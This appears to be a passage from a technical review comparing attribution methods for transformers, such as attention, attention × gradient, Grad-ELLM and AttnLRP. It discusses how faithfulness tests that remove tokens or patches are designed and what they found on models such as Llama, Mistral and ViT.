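The signed product of attention and gradient beats either one alone on three of the four datasets, but ignoring negative gradients improves the product on all four. Barkan and colleagues explain that BERT has a huge number of near-zero attention weights with negative gradients, and that the sum of their products can cancel the few large positive ones. When negative gradients are ignored, multiplying by attention adds only 0.002 to 0.016. On AG News, a simple attention score beats every version of the product.

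The sign of a product is also harder to interpret in a transformer. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (Ouyang, Chen and Epps, 2026) discusses this problem for a related score that averages the gradient as an attention table grows from zero to its actual values. When one head's attention is zero, the other heads and the skip connections still carry information to the output, so the model may already favour a class. A positive score then only means that the attention moved the output towards the class from that starting point.

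Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined gradients with the idea behind rollout. Their method computes the positive part of attention × gradient in each layer, averages it over the heads to get a table $\bar A$, and updates the total by

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

starting from the identity matrix. Suppose position 5 reads word 3 with a product of 0.4 in the first layer, and the final position reads position 5 with a product of 0.5 in the second. Word 3 then gets $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ through that route. The result is a useful heuristic but not an estimate of a removal effect, because the first layer's gradient already includes the path through the second layer.

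Poolpol and colleagues compared both ways of combining layers in their MRI model, using the test that blocks attention to patches. Lower is better.

| Ranking | All patches | First 30% of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.173 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.407 | 0.138 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.144 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.142 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.110 |

Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both multiply attention by its gradient, but only the rollout version did better than attention alone. It also had the lowest area over the first 30% of patches, which matters more for small removal sets. How a method combines layers can therefore matter as much as whether it uses the product, although the test covered only one model and measured drops in confidence instead of changed decisions.

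### Measuring a change without a flip

Counting flips can be misleading when a model can choose any token. In the earlier example of "film" and "movie", a removal might swap probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, which changes the choice but hardly changes the model's behaviour. Another removal might lower the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 and raise the second token's from 0.01 to 0.40. This makes the model much less certain, but it doesn't count as a flip because the top token stays the same.

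A graded measure compares the whole set of probabilities before and after a removal. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left[\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets have no tokens in common. The "film" example has a distance of 0.01, while the removal that changes no choice has a distance of 0.41. A ranking can therefore do well on this measure even if the removals it selects don't change any decisions.

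Their test also removes words at random. Each word's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability of keeping its vector in the retention test and of replacing it with zeros in the removal test. The researchers average the results over 15 random draws and divide by the effect of replacing every vector with zeros.

An earlier version of the test, by Zhao and Shan, used the raw scores. This favored methods with high average scores, because they kept more of the text. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while the gradient kept 21 and attention kept 17. Random scores then got a better retention result (0.132) than the gradient (0.087) or attention (0.052).

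Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$ (not an attention weight here), chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.40. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.22. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps or removes 22% of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

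The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it is still not a search for small removal sets. In the example, the top word is kept in 36% of the random removals. The result also depends on the sizes of the scores, not just their order, so two methods with identical rankings can get different results.

### Results for Llama-3.1-70B

Huang and Chan tested their method, Grad-ELLM, and several older methods on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model. Higher scores are better in both tests. The mean scores cover three classification datasets and two datasets of open-ended text.

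| Score | IMDb: retention | IMDb: removal | Mean retention | Mean removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.735 | 0.211 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.704 | 0.165 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Input × gradient | 0.698 | 0.170 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.745 | 0.185 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.715 | 0.207 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.707 | 0.182 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

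On IMDb, the gradient and input × gradient do worse than random scores in both tests. Integrated gradients has the best retention score, but attention has the best removal score by a clear margin. The retention scores may differ little because film reviews are repetitive, so a random half of a review often still shows whether the writer liked the film.

Attention also has the best mean retention score and is nearly tied for the best mean removal score. This is surprisingly good for the last layer's attention weights alone, given that attention did poorly in many of the early experiments.

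Grad-ELLM is attention × gradient with negative values set to zero. In one attention layer, the output at the final position is $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the attention to token $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector. Grad-ELLM computes the gradient $w$ of the next token's score with respect to $o$ and gives token $i$ the positive part of $\lambda_i (w \cdot v_i)$. By the chain rule, $w \cdot v_i$ is the derivative of that score with respect to $\lambda_i$.

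The version in the table, however, replaces one factor, the softmax weights, with the underlying query–key similarities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This gives more weight to tokens that received little attention. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers to combine for each model and dataset, using the same measure that they report. A lead of 0.004 over attention after this tuning is weak evidence that the gradient helps.

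For one of the two smaller models, Grad-ELLM had a higher mean removal score than attention, 0.919 against 0.768, but this depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On BoolQ, their scores were 2.398 and 1.574. Scores can exceed 1 when a partial removal changes the output more than replacing every vector with zeros does. Without BoolQ, attention has the higher mean, 0.567 against 0.550.

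The removal scores are also of little use for judging small sets. On SST2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, some methods did better than random scores, but only after removing about 60% of the text or more. At lower levels, the test couldn't show that any method found the important words.

Huang and Chan also ran the test with the model's original attention weights held fixed, so the model couldn't shift its attention elsewhere after words' vectors were removed. In this version, the gradient and input × gradient had better mean retention scores than attention in both smaller models. Attention's good results may therefore depend partly on letting the model redirect its attention during the test.

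### Counting changed decisions in language models

We can still count changed decisions if the prompt limits the possible answers. In another experiment, Huang and Chan told the models to answer only "Positive" or "Negative" for reviews and "true" or "false" for BoolQ. They deleted tokens in steps of 5% of the text and recorded how often the answer differed from the original. The table gives the area under the curve of this rate against the share of text deleted, and higher is better. "Attention × gradient" is Grad-ELLM with ordinary softmax weights.

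| Score | Llama 8B: IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ | Mistral 7B: IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.252 | 0.338 | 0.262 | 0.227 | 0.323 | 0.261 |
| Gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.306 |
| Input × gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.281 |
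| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.349 | 0.258 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

These results are more directly relevant to removal sets than the graded scores are. Attention × gradient beats attention on two of the three datasets with Llama but loses to it on all three with Mistral, so its consistent advantage in the one-layer models has not carried over to these larger models. The earlier deletion experiments with attention from inside BERT and related models also gave mixed results.

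The task makes a large difference. On film reviews, the gradient and input × gradient do about as well as a random order in most cases, but on BoolQ they have the two highest scores in the table for both models. Polarity alone can't explain this, because attention also has no sign and still does well on the reviews.

The areas roughly correspond to flip fractions. A decision that changes after 30% of the deletions and doesn't change back contributes 0.70 to the area. If no decisions change back, value zeroing's average area of 0.286 for Llama corresponds to a mean flip fraction of 0.71, compared with 0.77 for a random order. These fractions may be so high partly because many texts never flip. Half of the sampled reviews are positive and half negative, and the model probably gives every review the same answer once all the text is gone. About half would then end with their original class, whatever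 the ranking.

Value zeroing replaces one token's value vectors with zeros and measures how much the other tokens' representations change. It did slightly better than attention on average with Llama and slightly worse with Mistral. On IMDb with Llama, it took 45.2 seconds per text, compared with 0.31 seconds for attention and 0.32 for Grad-ELLM. Using attention to choose the first words to remove is almost 150 times faster, with little loss of quality in these tests.

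In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a predictor of removal effects that uses attention as its input. It treats each head's attention as a separate feature and learns a weight for each head from the measured effects of removing parts of a text. They report that the resulting scores do about as well as methods that perform many removals for every new text, with much less computation. The learned weights help determine which heads matter, as gradients do in attention × gradient, but they stay the same for every text instead of being specific to one output.

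### A decision with many alternatives

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) counted changed decisions in transformer-style networks of a different kind, which plan delivery routes by choosing the next stop from a map with 50 customers. Afifi ranked the locations by the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input.

Disturbing only the location that the gradient ranked highest changed 46% to 52% of decisions in the six networks. The three methods differed by no more than 0.02 on average, even though they highlighted different kinds of constraints, such as vehicle capacity or delivery times. Afifi did not compare them with attention or either product.

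These percentages are far higher than the top-word results for text classifiers, but they don't necessarily mean the explanations are better. If the top location is the customer the network was about to choose, disturbing it could easily change the decision. The architecture also accounts for some of the changes. In copies of the networks with random weights, the same test changed 27% of decisions for the ordinary attention encoder and 12% to 14% for the two graph encoders.

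Disturbing more locations had surprisingly little extra effect. Disturbing the top five changed 47% to 56% of decisions, and the log-probability of the original choice fell less on average with three locations than with one. This could be another effect of ignoring polarity. Each location's score adds up absolute values, so strong rivals to the chosen customer can rank near the top, and disturbing a rival may make the original choice more likely.

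### Changing how gradients pass through a transformer

Some methods, such as AttnLRP, keep the basic form of input × gradient but change how the gradient passes backward through attention and normalization, where the ordinary version works poorly. Nishankar and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules for an attention layer.

The layer's output is a product of attention weights and value vectors. In the earlier example of $y = x_1 x_2$, input × gradient gave each factor full credit, which counted the output twice. AttnLRP avoids this by giving half of the credit to the attention weights and half to the values. It then passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax, using a linear approximation, and divides it between the queries and keys.

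Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, AttnLRP gives each attention weight credit equal to half of its attention × gradient, calculated with the changed rules in the layers above. The product is therefore an intermediate step in AttnLRP, which continues backward to the words or image patches.

Nishankar and colleagues tested AttnLRP on ViT-B/16 and found that its highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object in 83% of images. The rate was 64% for both input × gradient and attention rollout. A random pixel would fall inside the box about 60% of the time because the boxes are large. AttnLRP's higher rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that removing the pixels would change the decision. AttnLRP's published rules also didn't cover the forms of attention in the other six transformer designs in the study.

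Arora and colleagues compare several of these methods for ranking parts of a language model instead of words. A benchmark called MIB pairs two prompts with different correct answers. To test a ranking, researchers keep the top-ranked parts at their values from the first prompt and set all the others to their values from the second. They then check how strongly the model still prefers the first prompt's answer.

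Estimating the effect of each replacement with input × gradient is often called attribution patching. AttnLRP, GIM and RelP all modify this estimate by changing the backward rules. Arora and colleagues' own method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns an ordering of the parts by repeatedly choosing a random number of them to keep and adjusting the scores so that the kept parts preserve the answer.

The paper proves that the gradient at the first training step equals input × gradient, up to a constant shift in the scores, so any later improvement must come from testing parts together and correcting that initial estimate. On the benchmark's hidden test data, the method scored 5.6, while the next best entry scored 1.95. It also significantly outperformed all the baselines in the paper's own tests, including input × gradient, integrated gradients, AttnLRP and GIM. Searches had a similar advantage over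 fixed rankings of words, although this method learns an ordering for a whole task instead of a single text.

The benchmark's main score is a poor measure of how well a method finds small sets. It is the area under a curve from 0.1% to 100% of the model's parts, so half of the curve's range covers cases where the model keeps more than 50% of them. Even a random order gets about 0.25 from that half. Arora and colleagues add a compactness score that counts how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives more weight to small sets. This comes close to counting unchanged decisions, but it applies to sets of model parts that are kept, not sets that are removed.

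### A near-zero faithfulness score

Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness directly, by changing random groups of pixels and checking whether groups with higher total scores caused larger changes in the output. Input × gradient did badly, with an average faithfulness correlation of −0.019 on ViT-B/16 and between −0.037 and 0.058 across all eight models.

The other methods did no better. All the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57). The near-zero result is therefore not evidence against input × gradient in particular.

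The design of the test probably explains much of the problem. Each group contained 224 features, which is less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 image if each feature is a pixel. Changing so few scattered pixels may hardly affect the output. Each correlation also came from only 20 groups. If there were no relationship, random variation would give such correlations a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is close to the typical value of 0.234 reported for individual images.

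The benchmark also used the absolute value of every score, so it did not test signed input × gradient and would have hidden any benefit from knowing a score's sign. It did not include attention × gradient either, and its correlations don't measure how many patches must be removed to change the predicted class.

A second measure, which changed pixels in larger groups, separated the methods slightly better. On ViT-B/16, input × gradient scored −0.083, the gradient −0.050 and attention rollout −0.120, while two methods that hide parts of the image scored 0.079 and 0.089. But the differences across models were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and some methods had positive scores on one model and negative scores on another.

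### Using scores to guide a translation model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues evaluated scores by testing whether they could help train another model. They used a translation model to score how much each source word mattered for each translated word, then fed the scores into the attention layers of a smaller model. They rated scores as better if the smaller model's translations were closer to the reference, as measured by word overlap (BLEU).

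With scores from Marian-MT, attention, value zeroing and Layer Gradient × Activation improved translations most, and the largest gains for the three language pairs were between 20.0 and 28.8 BLEU points. The gradient, input × gradient and integrated gradients gave smaller and less consistent gains. But with attention from the larger mBART model, three of the four ways of adding the scores made German–English translations worse than using no scores.

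These gains don't measure the effect of removing inputs. In their main experiments, Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the scores using the reference translation, so the scores gave the smaller model information about the answer it had to produce. They also found that the most useful scores were the ones another transformer could reproduce most accurately. Attention may therefore have done well partly because its scores were already in a form that an attention layer could use.

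Layer Gradient × Activation, computed at the encoder's last layer, did better than input × gradient at the word vectors. The last layer's representations already combine information from many words, which may be useful to another translation model but doesn't show which original word to remove.
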